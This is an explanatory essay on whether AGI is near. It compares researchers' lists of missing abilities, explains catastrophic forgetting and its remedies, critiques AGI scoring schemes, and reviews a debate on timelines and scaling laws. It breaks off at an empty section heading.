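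They can also point to the speed of change. The best score on FrontierMath was 40.7% at the end of 2025, and nine months later Astra got 97.6% on its hardest tier. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI first resolved a fairly well-known open problem with a language model in May 2026, exactly six months before Alpöge's release. Someone who called mathematics a weak point in early 2025 would have looked wrong by the end of 2026, and the same could happen to someone who now cites AutomationBench.

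Sceptics think that mathematics is a special case. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times, and Lean rejects every flawed attempt using very little computing power. Nobody can run a merger or bring up a child thousands of times to see which approach works. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. Deep Blue is a precedent, because it excelled at chess but could do nothing else.

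The comparison is limited because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Astra can also write software, draft legal documents and learn unfamiliar games. But the pattern isn't fully explained by how easily a computer can check the answers. Astra fails at most AutomationBench tasks, even though that benchmark also has a scoring rule, so developers could train on similar tasks. Perhaps business software is messier than mathematics, or perhaps developers have put less effort into it. If too little effort is the reason, these scores should rise quickly in the next models. If they stay low despite heavy training, the sceptics' case will become much stronger.

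Whether AGI has arrived depends partly on the definition. If any system that can attempt an open-ended set of tasks counts, AGI existed before Astra. To meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, Brockman would need to show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's figures for computer and professional tasks fall well short of showing that. Hassabis's definition includes lasting learning from experience, which none of these results measures.

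Whether AGI is close is harder to say. The results of 2026 are a good reason to expect it sooner than people did in January, because AI beat careful forecasts on a problem chosen in advance as especially hard. How much sooner depends on how long AI will take to master the kinds of work that can't be checked automatically, as Lean checks proofs, and the Riemann proof is little help in estimating that.

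## What do researchers say is still missing?

Astra can master an unfamiliar game in about as few moves as a person, but it carries none of what it learned into the next game. Researchers who list the missing parts of AGI nearly always include some form of this ability to retain what was learned. They disagree about what else is missing, and about whether the missing parts need ordinary engineering or new ideas.

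### Eight lists

In January 2025 Hassabis told Big Technology that models lacked reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task into smaller tasks and those into still smaller ones. He also said they were inconsistent and couldn't invent their own scientific hypotheses. In Y Combinator's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview published in April 2026, he named continual learning, long-term reasoning, memory and consistency. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, a forum post that collects his remarks, also lists a world model, which is a general ability to predict how the real world behaves.

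*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from tests of human intelligence. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Yarrow, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems. Karpathy gave his list in his October 2025 interview with Patel. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and has since left, spoke to Patel a month later. LeCun named four missing abilities in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

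The most recent list comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. They founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and explained why in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an October 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast.

| Who and when | Continual learning | Memory | Learning from less data | Reliability | Also missing |
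|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, March 2024 | | Yes | | | Understanding the physical world, reasoning, planning |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | | Yes | | Yes | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, inventing hypotheses |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | | Partly | Parts of vision, hearing, reasoning and speed |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | | | Computer use, better handling of images and sound |
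| Sutskever, November 2025 | Yes | | Yes | | Generalising as well as people do |
| Yarrow, 2025 | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Hierarchical planning, learning from video, generalisation |
| Hassabis, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Long-term reasoning |
| Sutton and Javed, October 2026 | Yes | | | | Learning from experience instead of from people |

All eight lists include continual learning or memory, but they aren't all independent, because Hassabis appears twice and the others follow one another's work. The sources also mean different things by these terms. Karpathy complains that you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* describes the memory problem as assistants losing track of important information in long conversations. Sutton wants systems that never stop learning, and considers the phrase "continual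 learning" redundant because all learning is continual.

The lists conflict over how much general intelligence requires. Hassabis requires AGI to be able to invent theories, as in his Einstein Test. Hendrycks and colleagues require only the abilities of a well-educated adult, and few such adults have invented a theory. Their list omits learning from less data because their tests measure what a system can do, not how much training it needed. It also omits acting on one's own initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that their definition leaves unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies.

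Yarrow makes the strongest claim, that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems. On learning from less data, Yarrow cites DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, which studied 971,000 human games (about 18.5 years of play at ten minutes each) and then played 60,000 years' worth against itself. One reader replied that OpenAI's o3 had reached human level on an early version of ARC-AGI, whose puzzles give only a few examples each. o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle but had to settle on one answer, so it couldn't keep guessing until it was right.

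Astra's games are stronger evidence against Yarrow. Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays within the human range of efficiency, although ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved a game might explore far more than a person would. Models still need vastly more data than people do to acquire their abilities in training, but the best ones can now apply them to some new problems after very little experience.

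Yarrow also says Sutskever identified reliability as possibly the hardest problem. Sutskever's remarks, from 2023, were more guarded. He said that language models might be like his Tesla, which seemed able to do everything but was still far from reliable enough. He didn't expect the models to disappoint economically, but when Patel asked what would explain it if they did, he named reliability again.

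### Why new learning overwrites old

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of parameters. When developers train it on new data, they adjust those parameters to reduce the error on that data, even if earlier tasks depend on the old values. Performance on the earlier tasks can then collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A network with only two parameters can show the effect. Suppose it multiplies its first input by $w_1$ and its second by $w_2$, then adds the results. In task A the inputs are 1 and 1, and the right answer is 2. The network has learned this with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3. Changing $w_2$ doesn't affect the answer to task B because the second input is 0, so training raises $w_1$ from 1 to 3. The network now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has gone from 2 to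 4.

The network had enough capacity for both tasks, since $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ solve A and B. Training on B alone doesn't find these values because the data for B contain no information about A.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, describe four families of classical remedies. In the example they would work like this:

- Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. With both tasks in the mix, training arrives at 3 and −1.
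- Regularisation penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. If the penalty counts as much as the error on B, $w_1$ stops at 2. The network then answers 3 on task A and 2 on task B, so it has half forgotten one and half learned the other.
- Gradient methods permit only changes that leave old answers alone. Here that means lowering $w_2$ by as much as $w_1$ rises, which also leads to 3 and −1.
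- Architectural methods give the new task parameters of its own. Nothing is lost, but the network may have to keep growing, and it needs a way to tell which task it is facing.

Real models are harder to protect because each old ability depends on a huge number of parameters, and every additional task leaves less freedom to change them. Still, replay works well for developers who have the old data. Hou and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers trained models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters on new text with almost no loss on the old. The researchers mixed in a small share of the original text and adjusted the size of the training steps.

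Later stages of training cause more trouble. In one study the survey describes, repeated rounds of fine-tuning weakened models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and the decline was greater in larger models, at least between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Another found that training on new tasks also eroded models' safety training. But some of the damage may be superficial. A third study found that models had partly stopped applying knowledge they still had, and that freezing their lowest layers largely prevented this.

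A model tends to forget less when it learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, than when it copies answers from elsewhere, because copying changes its existing behaviour more. This is encouraging for AI companies, which already use a lot of reinforcement learning.

A model that learns from everyone who uses it would face further problems. It couldn't keep all its old training data available, its tasks would arrive without labels, and some users would teach it false things. If one customer corrected its accounting, the company would also have to ensure that the correction didn't cause errors in another customer's accounts.

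### Recycling idle units

According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and his colleagues in Alberta published in *Nature* in 2024. They designed it for a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new.

They demonstrated the problem by training a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. With ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler network's. Many of its units, the artificial nerve cells that make up a network, no longer did anything useful.

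Continual backpropagation adds one step to ordinary training. The program keeps a running score for each unit, based on how active the unit is and how strongly it influences the units after it. Occasionally, the program resets a unit with a very low score by giving it new random incoming connections. It sets the outgoing connections to zero so that the change doesn't disturb the rest of the network, and it doesn't reset the unit again until the unit has had time to become useful. With this step added, the network kept learning new pairs well.

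The researchers tested the network on the pair it had just learned, not on pairs it had learned long before. Their experiment therefore shows that a network can keep learning, but provides little evidence about whether it retains what it learned earlier.

The usefulness score could help with forgetting too. If a program can identify which parts of a network matter, it can protect them and let the rest change. Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, also in Alberta, published a method along these lines in 2024 and tested it on networks much smaller than today's language models. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works near that scale, so "totally curable" is still a forecast.

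### What notes and long contexts can replace

Today's products mostly avoid the problem by leaving the model's parameters unchanged and putting new information into its context, the text available to it while it works. Karpathy compares the context to a person's working memory, and the knowledge in the parameters to a hazy recollection of something read long ago.

Patel illustrated the difference with Meta's Llama 3. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it has less than a tenth of a bit of parameter storage per training token. It stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, some 35 million times as much. This helps explain why a model can quote a contract it has just read but gets the details of a famous book wrong.

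The drawback is how much memory this takes. Someone who reads, writes and hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 5 million words in a working year, or roughly 6.5 million tokens. Llama 3 would need about 2 terabytes of memory to hold them. Newer designs need less, but keeping a whole career in view would still be wasteful. Hassabis told Big Technology in January 2026 that a model should store only the important things, as the brain does.

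External memory, in which the harness saves notes for later, is cheaper than changing the model's parameters. Hou and colleagues describe how it has developed from looking up documents to keeping memories across sessions, building libraries of reusable skills and revising the agent's own working rules. Notes have other advantages over parameter changes, because users can read, correct and delete them, and adding one doesn't overwrite another. But the system has to retrieve the right note at the right time, and a page of advice can't give a novice an experienced barrister's skill at cross-examining witnesses.

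Khoja, who co-wrote the definition paper, and Hiscott call using long contexts in place of memory a "capability contortion" that becomes impractical over weeks or months (*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, 2025). In the April 2026 interview, Hassabis agreed with the host that such arrangements are a stopgap, according to a Korean translation, *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*. Hassabis, who studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, explained that the brain replays important experiences during sleep and learns from them. Replay in neural networks works on a similar principle.

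Lasting learning may not have to change a model's parameters. If an agent with good notes did a job as well after six months as an employee who had learned from experience, an employer wouldn't care where the agent stored what it had learned. Critics of relying on notes are predicting that no such agent will appear, at least for jobs that depend more on skill and judgement than on facts.

No result from 2026 has settled the matter. Astra learns new games only within its context. Hou and colleagues mention on-policy self-distillation among newer ways of changing a model's parameters. In this method, a model trains on its own answers, with a copy of the model that is given extra information serving as the teacher. Researchers use such different set-ups that it is hard to say which method is best. They were still publishing new remedies in October, including one in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting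 in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026).

### Ten abilities, each worth 10%

Most of the lists name gaps without measuring them, but Hendrycks and colleagues tried to quantify what is missing. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they divide cognition into ten abilities. The division comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on which test results correlate. Nearly all major intelligence tests now draw on this theory.

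| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
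| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone rotates it | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

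The paper specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can assess a system by hand or with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the exact questions, but the score depends more on the assessor's judgement. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave ChatGPT zero for long-term memory storage, even though it could already save notes about its users in 2025. Presumably they thought the notes fell too far short of what people can do.

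*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing its ten domains in advance, so nobody can drop a domain because a favourite model fails it. But the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines were chosen later, and the weights are hard to defend in detail. For example, planning counts for 1% of the total and the ten speed tests share 10%, so moving a mouse pointer quickly appears to count as much as planning.

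Tests designed for people also may not mean the same thing for machines. Yarrow points out that GPT-4 scored well above 100 on IQ tests, yet nobody concluded that it was a general intelligence. The ten-part test is much broader than an IQ test and gave GPT-4 only 27%, so it avoids the crudest form of this problem.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra has no official score. Astra would probably do better than GPT-5 at inferring unstated rules, judging by its games. If it got zero for long-term storage and full marks for everything else, it would score 90%.

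### An average can hide a zero

GPT-5's 57% is an average of ten ability scores, so it doesn't show that the model is just over halfway to AGI. As percentages of full marks, the scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The 90 for knowledge and the two 100s make up more than half of the total, while the zero for long-term storage lowers the average by only ten points. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 without any measurable progress on long-term storage, the ability that most researchers consider missing.

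Henry Molaison's case shows how much a score of zero on one ability can matter. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. His IQ remained above average and he could hold a conversation, so an average over ten abilities would have made him look nearly unimpaired, even though he needed care for the rest of his life.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that penalises such gaps. It uses a family of averages:

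$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. $\mathrm{AGI}_p$ is the ordinary average when $p = 1$, approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when $p = -1$. A system that scores 100 and 25 on two abilities would get 62.5, 50 and 40 respectively. Fourati's final score is the average of $\mathrm{AGI}_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

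| Model | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -0.5$ | $p = -1$ | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati, who started from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, also calculated the effect of raising only its long-term storage score, from 0 to 30%. The ordinary average would rise by just three points, to 61%, but the score from his formula would more than double, to about 55%. On this measure, a modest advance in continual learning would raise the score more than perfecting several of the other abilities.

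The exact numbers are not very reliable. The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero, so GPT-5 should get 0% in the middle column. It gets 16% because Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. That value is arbitrary, and if he had chosen one thousandth, GPT-5 would get 31%.

The measure also treats every zero as equally damaging. A deaf adult who scores zero for auditory processing and full marks for the other nine abilities would have an ordinary average of 90%, but Fourati's formula gives about 38%. Deafness doesn't remove most of a person's general intelligence, whereas Molaison's memory loss left him unable to live independently. To judge how much a gap matters, we would need to know how many other things depend on the missing ability, and neither formula includes that.

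Fourati checks his 24% for GPT-5 against ARC-AGI-2, another set of puzzles, on which versions of the model scored roughly 10% and 18%. Those results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the puzzles don't test hearing, speed or memory from one day to the next, and a different benchmark would have given a different match.

### Engineering, a breakthrough or a different approach

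Khoja and Hiscott, who wrote their article with substantial help from Hendrycks, judged how big an advance would be needed to fix each of GPT-5's weak points. The smallest kind of advance is business-as-usual research and engineering. Next is a standard breakthrough, like OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024. The largest is a paradigm shift on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models.

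| Gap | Their evidence in October 2025 | Advance they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | From 43.8% (GPT-4o) to 70.8% (GPT-5) on part of the SPACE benchmark; people average 88.9% | Ordinary engineering |
| Spatial working memory | From 38.8% to 59.7% on MindCube, still below people | Ordinary engineering |
| Hallucination | GPT-5 invented answers to over 30% of SimpleQA questions; Claude models did so far less | Ordinary engineering |
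| Hearing and speech | A start-up's voice models beat those of the big companies | Ordinary engineering |
| World modelling | The best models barely beat chance at judging whether videos were physically plausible | Ordinary engineering |
| Continual learning | Both GPT models scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

They make a good case when they can point to a trend or to a company that has already done better. They also argue that some apparent failures of reasoning are really problems with perception. Models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text, and an engineer found that just enlarging some ARC-AGI puzzles made models much worse at them.

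The article's argument is weakest on world modelling. With no trend to extrapolate, it relies on the general observation that progress in AI improves many abilities at once. Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. His forecast has a similar weakness, because no model can score that high without earning at least half the marks for long-term storage, the gap that the article calls the most uncertain.

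Hassabis is less sure what kind of advance is needed. He told Y Combinator that current methods will probably be part of the final design, and he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about fifty-fifty. Karpathy called the remaining problems tractable but difficult, and expected solving them to take about a decade.

Sutton thinks much more is missing. According to Sequoia Capital, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. This figure isn't a measurement, and may come from his usual description of an agent as having four parts: a way of choosing actions, a way of judging how well things are going, perception, and a model of what its actions will lead to. He and Javed also argue for the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulation of it, so whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation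 and needs constant updating. They therefore call training on synthetic (computer-generated) data "a big mistake".

The hypothesis is plausible, and it is a strong argument against relying on a model that never learns after its release. But it doesn't show that developers have to start again without language models, because a model that learned first from text and then from experience would meet the objection. People also learn a great deal from what others have written before they find out the rest for themselves.

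LeCun goes further than Sutton and holds that language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence. In the Fridman interview he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes of visual data, about 50 times the text used to train a large model. He concludes that machines must learn how the world works from something like video. A model can predict text by giving a probability to each possible next word, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and most of their detail, such as the movement of every leaf, is unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun's systems, including V-JEPA 2, therefore predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than its pixels.

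The byte count alone is a poor argument, because most of what reaches the eye is repetitive and children born blind grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. The models' near-chance performance at judging whether videos are physically plausible is better evidence for LeCun. A clear test of his view would be to train language models on more images and video in the ordinary way. If they then reached human level on the plausibility videos, that would show world modelling was an engineering problem.

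The argument about video shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as progress. One reader offered to bet Yarrow that a neutral panel would find a 2025 model's videos more realistic than a 2023 model's. Yarrow offered a different bet, that an expert would agree language models had made no real progress on learning from video without predicting pixels. Yarrow could have won that bet even if the reader was right that the videos had become more realistic.

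Some critics doubt that a list of abilities can capture what is missing. The forum post *a bad definition of agi*, which appeared a week after the definition paper, argues that language models lack something most people have but nobody can quite name. Its example is a hairdresser who gives a customer exactly the haircut he asked for and then tells him that he looks awful. This hairdresser might get full marks on all ten abilities. The post may be right that something is missing, but researchers can't test for it or try to build it until somebody says what it is.

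## Does a short list of missing parts mean that AGI is near?

Khoja and Hiscott found six gaps in GPT-5 and expected ordinary engineering to close five of them. A list that short makes AGI sound close. The usual reasoning goes like this:

1. Current systems lack only a few parts, and researchers can name them.
2. Researchers could probably supply each part within a few years.
3. Therefore AGI is probably a few years away.

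A short list of missing parts doesn't mean that AGI is near unless the list is complete and researchers will soon supply every part on it. People who argue this way seldom defend either assumption.

### "We just need X"

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who has worked at MIRI, criticised this reasoning in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He uses "AGI" to mean a system that can find new ways of working things out and then reshape the world with the results, as humanity has. Most of his criticism also applies to less demanding definitions. He kept hearing that AI needed just one more thing, but people named different things, including memory, self-play, continual learning, networks that modify their own parameters, and AI that does AI research.

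He answered that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nobody can see a reason it wouldn't. Engineers have to work out how it will carry the load. "Continual learning" likewise names a result that researchers want, not a way to get it. Replay and continual backpropagation are methods, but nobody has shown that either works in a large model that learns from all its users.

People also mistake a weak example of an ability for the ability itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against copies of itself, which gave it an endless supply of games at rising difficulty. Benson-Tilsen points out that children's play is far richer than this, so AlphaZero's success doesn't show that AI can now learn anything through self-play. Oettinger's mechanical dictionary was likewise a weak example of translation, and ChatGPT's saved notes are a weak example of memory.

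A list also contains only the gaps that somebody has noticed. This point came up in a debate between Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher who has worked at MIRI. They continued the debate in writing as *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski reports that Mateusz, an audience member, compared the debate to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen would name a shortcoming of language models, Demski would suggest a way around it, and Benson-Tilsen would name another. Mateusz argued that after a few rounds, Demski should expect further shortcomings that nobody had put into words yet.

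Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, pointed out a weakness in the bridge comparison. Some things succeed unless something blocks them. Animal breeders, for example, get results without understanding much about what happens inside the animals. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders start with animals that evolution has already refined, whereas AI developers have no comparable stock of minds to select from.

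That reply understates what developers have to work with. Human writing is also the product of long refinement, and models are pretrained on a huge amount of it. In the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen answered that writing mostly records the results of thinking and leaves out the false starts and discarded ideas that led to them. He is right about the text, but reinforcement learning partly makes up for this gap, because the model produces its own false starts and learns from them.

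### Four parts at 80% each

An invented example shows how much the unstated assumptions matter. Suppose AGI needs four more parts, and researchers have an 80% chance of supplying each one within three years.

If each of the four outcomes has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If either all four happen or none do, perhaps because one new training method would supply all the parts, the chance stays at 80%.

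Now suppose the list has only a 60% chance of being complete, and any unlisted part would remain unsolved after three years. Both results then fall to 60% of their earlier values.

| | Parts are independent | Parts stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| The list is certainly complete | 41% | 80% |
| The list is 60% likely to be complete | 25% | 48% |

With these numbers, the chance of success depends most on how closely the parts are linked. Moving from independent parts to fully linked ones nearly doubles that chance, whereas making it certain that the list is complete raises it by two-thirds. Completeness would matter more than the link if the probability of a complete list were below about 51%. Under these assumptions that probability is 60%, so the total can't exceed 60% even with certain success on all four parts.

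Khoja and Hiscott argue that general progress in AI improves many abilities at once, which would link progress on one part to progress on the others. But GPT-5 improved greatly on GPT-4 without any gain in long-term memory storage, so at least one part seems fairly independent of the rest.

The completeness of a list is much harder to estimate. Researchers can't count the gaps they haven't noticed, so any figure, including 60%, is a guess.

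Pessimists can also abuse this arithmetic by splitting the work into so many steps that success looks hopeless. The list may include parts that aren't needed. If any three of the four were enough, the chance would be 82% instead of 41%, assuming independent parts and a complete list. The assumption that unlisted parts stay unsolved is pessimistic too. If researchers had an even chance of finding and supplying whatever was missing, the table's 25% would rise to 33%, and its 48% to 64%.

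### Demski's case for a short timeline

Demski began the written dialogue with a simple extrapolation. He rated GPT-1's writing (2018) at about elementary-school level and GPT-4's (2023) at about undergraduate level. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it wouldn't be odd, because the models learn from human-written text. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

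He then argued that developers had already raised the ceiling twice by changing how they train models. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people have written down in large quantities. From 2022, OpenAI also trained models on people's ratings of their answers. That raised the ceiling to whatever people can recognise as good, which is higher because a reader can appreciate a novel without being able to write one. From 2024, developers trained "reasoning models" on problems whose answers a computer can check. These models are limited by what someone can test, and tests can measure performance far above human level.

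Demski didn't accept that the whack-a-mole comparison counts against AGI. In AI safety, the first unnoticed problem may be fatal, but researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and keep trying. He also thought they didn't need to fix every shortcoming themselves, because AI that became good enough at AI research could help fix the rest.

His point about retries is a good reason to think that researchers will eventually find the missing parts, but a weaker reason to think they will do so soon, because each retry takes time and nobody knows how many they will need. Cyc's developers, for example, were also able to retry, and they kept doing so for almost 40 years.

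Benson-Tilsen agreed that progress would continue but did not agree that it would come from the same ideas. He wrote that if the number of horses pulling a carriage had doubled from one to two to four to eight, it would be a mistake to predict a horse-drawn carriage that could move a skyscraper. People did build more powerful vehicles, but they had to invent other technologies first. He thought the recent surge came from absorbing human text, a source that developers were already using fully.

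The two men also disagreed about how much data language models need. Demski doubted that they inherently need far more than people do, because some models in the BabyLM Challenge reached the level of GPT-2 after training on about as much language as a person encounters. Benson-Tilsen asked what that proved, since GPT-2 is much worse than current models. The result does show that such models can learn language from that little data, but it is far from showing that they could learn as well as a person from the same amount.

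Demski lowered his estimate of the chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2030 from about 50% to about 30% when he wrote out the steps. In an intelligence explosion, AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, which is more extreme than AGI as most people define it. Developers had made a major change of method about once every two years, and at that rate they would have time for only one or two more before AI became a real help with the research. Either those changes would have to be enough, or scaling alone would have to succeed before the money for it ran short around 2028.

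Benson-Tilsen still didn't understand how anyone arrived at 30%. He argued that to predict success within a few years, you would need evidence that the core of the problem is already solved, like the evidence engineers might have from a working model of a new kind of bridge. Without it, he thought forecasts should spread the probability over many decades.

That advice is sensible, but his own numbers don't follow it very closely. In 2023 he put his median date for AGI at around 2075, calling this little more than a guess. Spreading the 50% chance of AGI by then evenly over the 50 years from 2025 would give about 5% for the first five years, but in the discussion under the dialogue he gave 0.5% to 1% for AGI by 2030. He could argue that the early years are less likely because the necessary ideas have to come first. But then he is claiming to know something about how far away those ideas are,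 and he gives little more evidence for this than Demski gives for the opposite.

### Could scaling supply the missing parts?

People who expect AGI soon can also reply that the list is misleading because nobody will have to build the missing parts one by one. Translation was once a separate research field with its own dictionaries and grammars, and the Cyc project was devoted to common sense. Language models acquired a good deal of both abilities, along with arithmetic and programming, when developers trained larger networks on more text, and nobody designed a separate part for translation. If scaling produced those abilities, it may also produce the missing ones.

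Supporters of this view often cite Sutton's "bitter lesson", his observation that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on researchers' own knowledge of a subject. Benson-Tilsen points out that somebody still has to invent the general methods, so people are wrong to conclude from this lesson that only computing power matters. Sutton evidently agrees, since he founded a company to look for new methods.

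Scaling does have something that the forecasters of 1957 lacked, a formula that fits the data well. During pretraining, a model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. It is the average cost of recording what actually came next, so a model that gives the right continuation a high probability has a low loss. Loss falls with computing power roughly like this:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

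Here $C$ is the computing power used in training and $L(C)$ is the resulting loss. No model can get below the loss $L_\infty$, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Researchers find the constants $C_0$ and $\alpha$ by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. The formula applies when developers increase network size and the amount of training text in sensible proportion.

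In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, fitted a version without the floor and found that $\alpha$ was about 0.05. With that value, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The improvement is slow but so regular that companies could estimate the loss before they paid for the computers, which is why they have been willing to spend so much on large training runs.

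But the formula predicts loss, not abilities. Suppose that predicting one piece of text in 10,000 requires following a long argument, and that a model without this ability has 5 bits more loss on each such piece. Learning to follow long arguments would then lower its average loss by 0.0005 bits. If the loss was 2 bits, that is a drop of 0.025%, the same drop the formula would predict from half a percent more computing power. A model could therefore gain or lack an important ability with hardly any visible effect on the curve.

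The formula also describes how well a model predicts text similar to its training data, with parameters that developers freeze after training. It therefore doesn't estimate how well a system would learn from its own experience at work. It also doesn't guarantee enough text, money or electricity to keep going.

Demski, who is fairly optimistic about the present approach, didn't think scaling would be enough by itself. He estimated that training runs in July 2030 could use 568 times as much computing power as those of July 2025. If nothing else changed, he would put the chance of superhuman AI by then at no more than 10%. By Kaplan's version of the formula, that increase would lower the loss by about 27%, but nobody knows what a model with that loss could do.

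### What happened to reasoning

Progress in reasoning offers a test of the scaling argument. In January 2025 Hassabis listed reasoning among the abilities that models lacked, and Demski had a similar impression later that year. When he asked models to prove new theorems, the proofs looked plausible but contained a basic mistake, usually assuming what they were meant to prove. With newer versions, the mistake was still there but harder to spot. By November 2026, Claude had supplied crucial steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

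So researchers did largely supply one of the missing parts, reasoning, in under two years, and they did it without building a separate component. Both facts support the optimists. But the improvement didn't come from simply making pretraining bigger, since companies apparently didn't go far beyond the scale of GPT-4.5's training run in 2025.

The main change was the training on checkable problems that Demski described, which developers then also scaled up. The formula for pretraining loss didn't predict any of this. Scaling was necessary, but someone first had to find a method worth scaling, as Benson-Tilsen said.

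Reasoning also remained on the list in April 2026, when Hassabis named long-term reasoning as missing. A word like "reasoning" covers everything from solving a school algebra problem to planning a hospital, so the hardest examples of an ability can still be missing after the easiest have been solved.

The result for reasoning may not carry over to the other parts. Benson-Tilsen compared AI training with evolution, which selected changes to the brain by how well an animal did over its whole life. A change that helped only after 20 years could still survive. AI training gives most of its feedback on short tasks with clear scores, so he expected developers to go after the easiest gains and produce systems with lopsided abilities. Mathematical reasoning suits such training, but finding out whether a system has learned a job well over six months takes six months, unless developers can devise a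 good short test.

Benson-Tilsen had also listed things he thought language models probably wouldn't do within a few years, including originating many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find interesting, doing insightful science without help, and matching current models with 300 times less training data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't clearly refute any of these predictions. Claude didn't work alone, and mathematicians can't say how many new concepts the proof contains until they understand it.

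Demski worried that people could always redefine creativity as whatever AI hasn't done yet. That is a danger, but Benson-Tilsen drew this particular line before the results of 2026. On theorem proving itself, that year's results fit Demski's view better. Demski expected that models would have to invent useful abstractions to keep improving at proofs, while Benson-Tilsen expected much less from the method.

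### Could AI find the missing parts?

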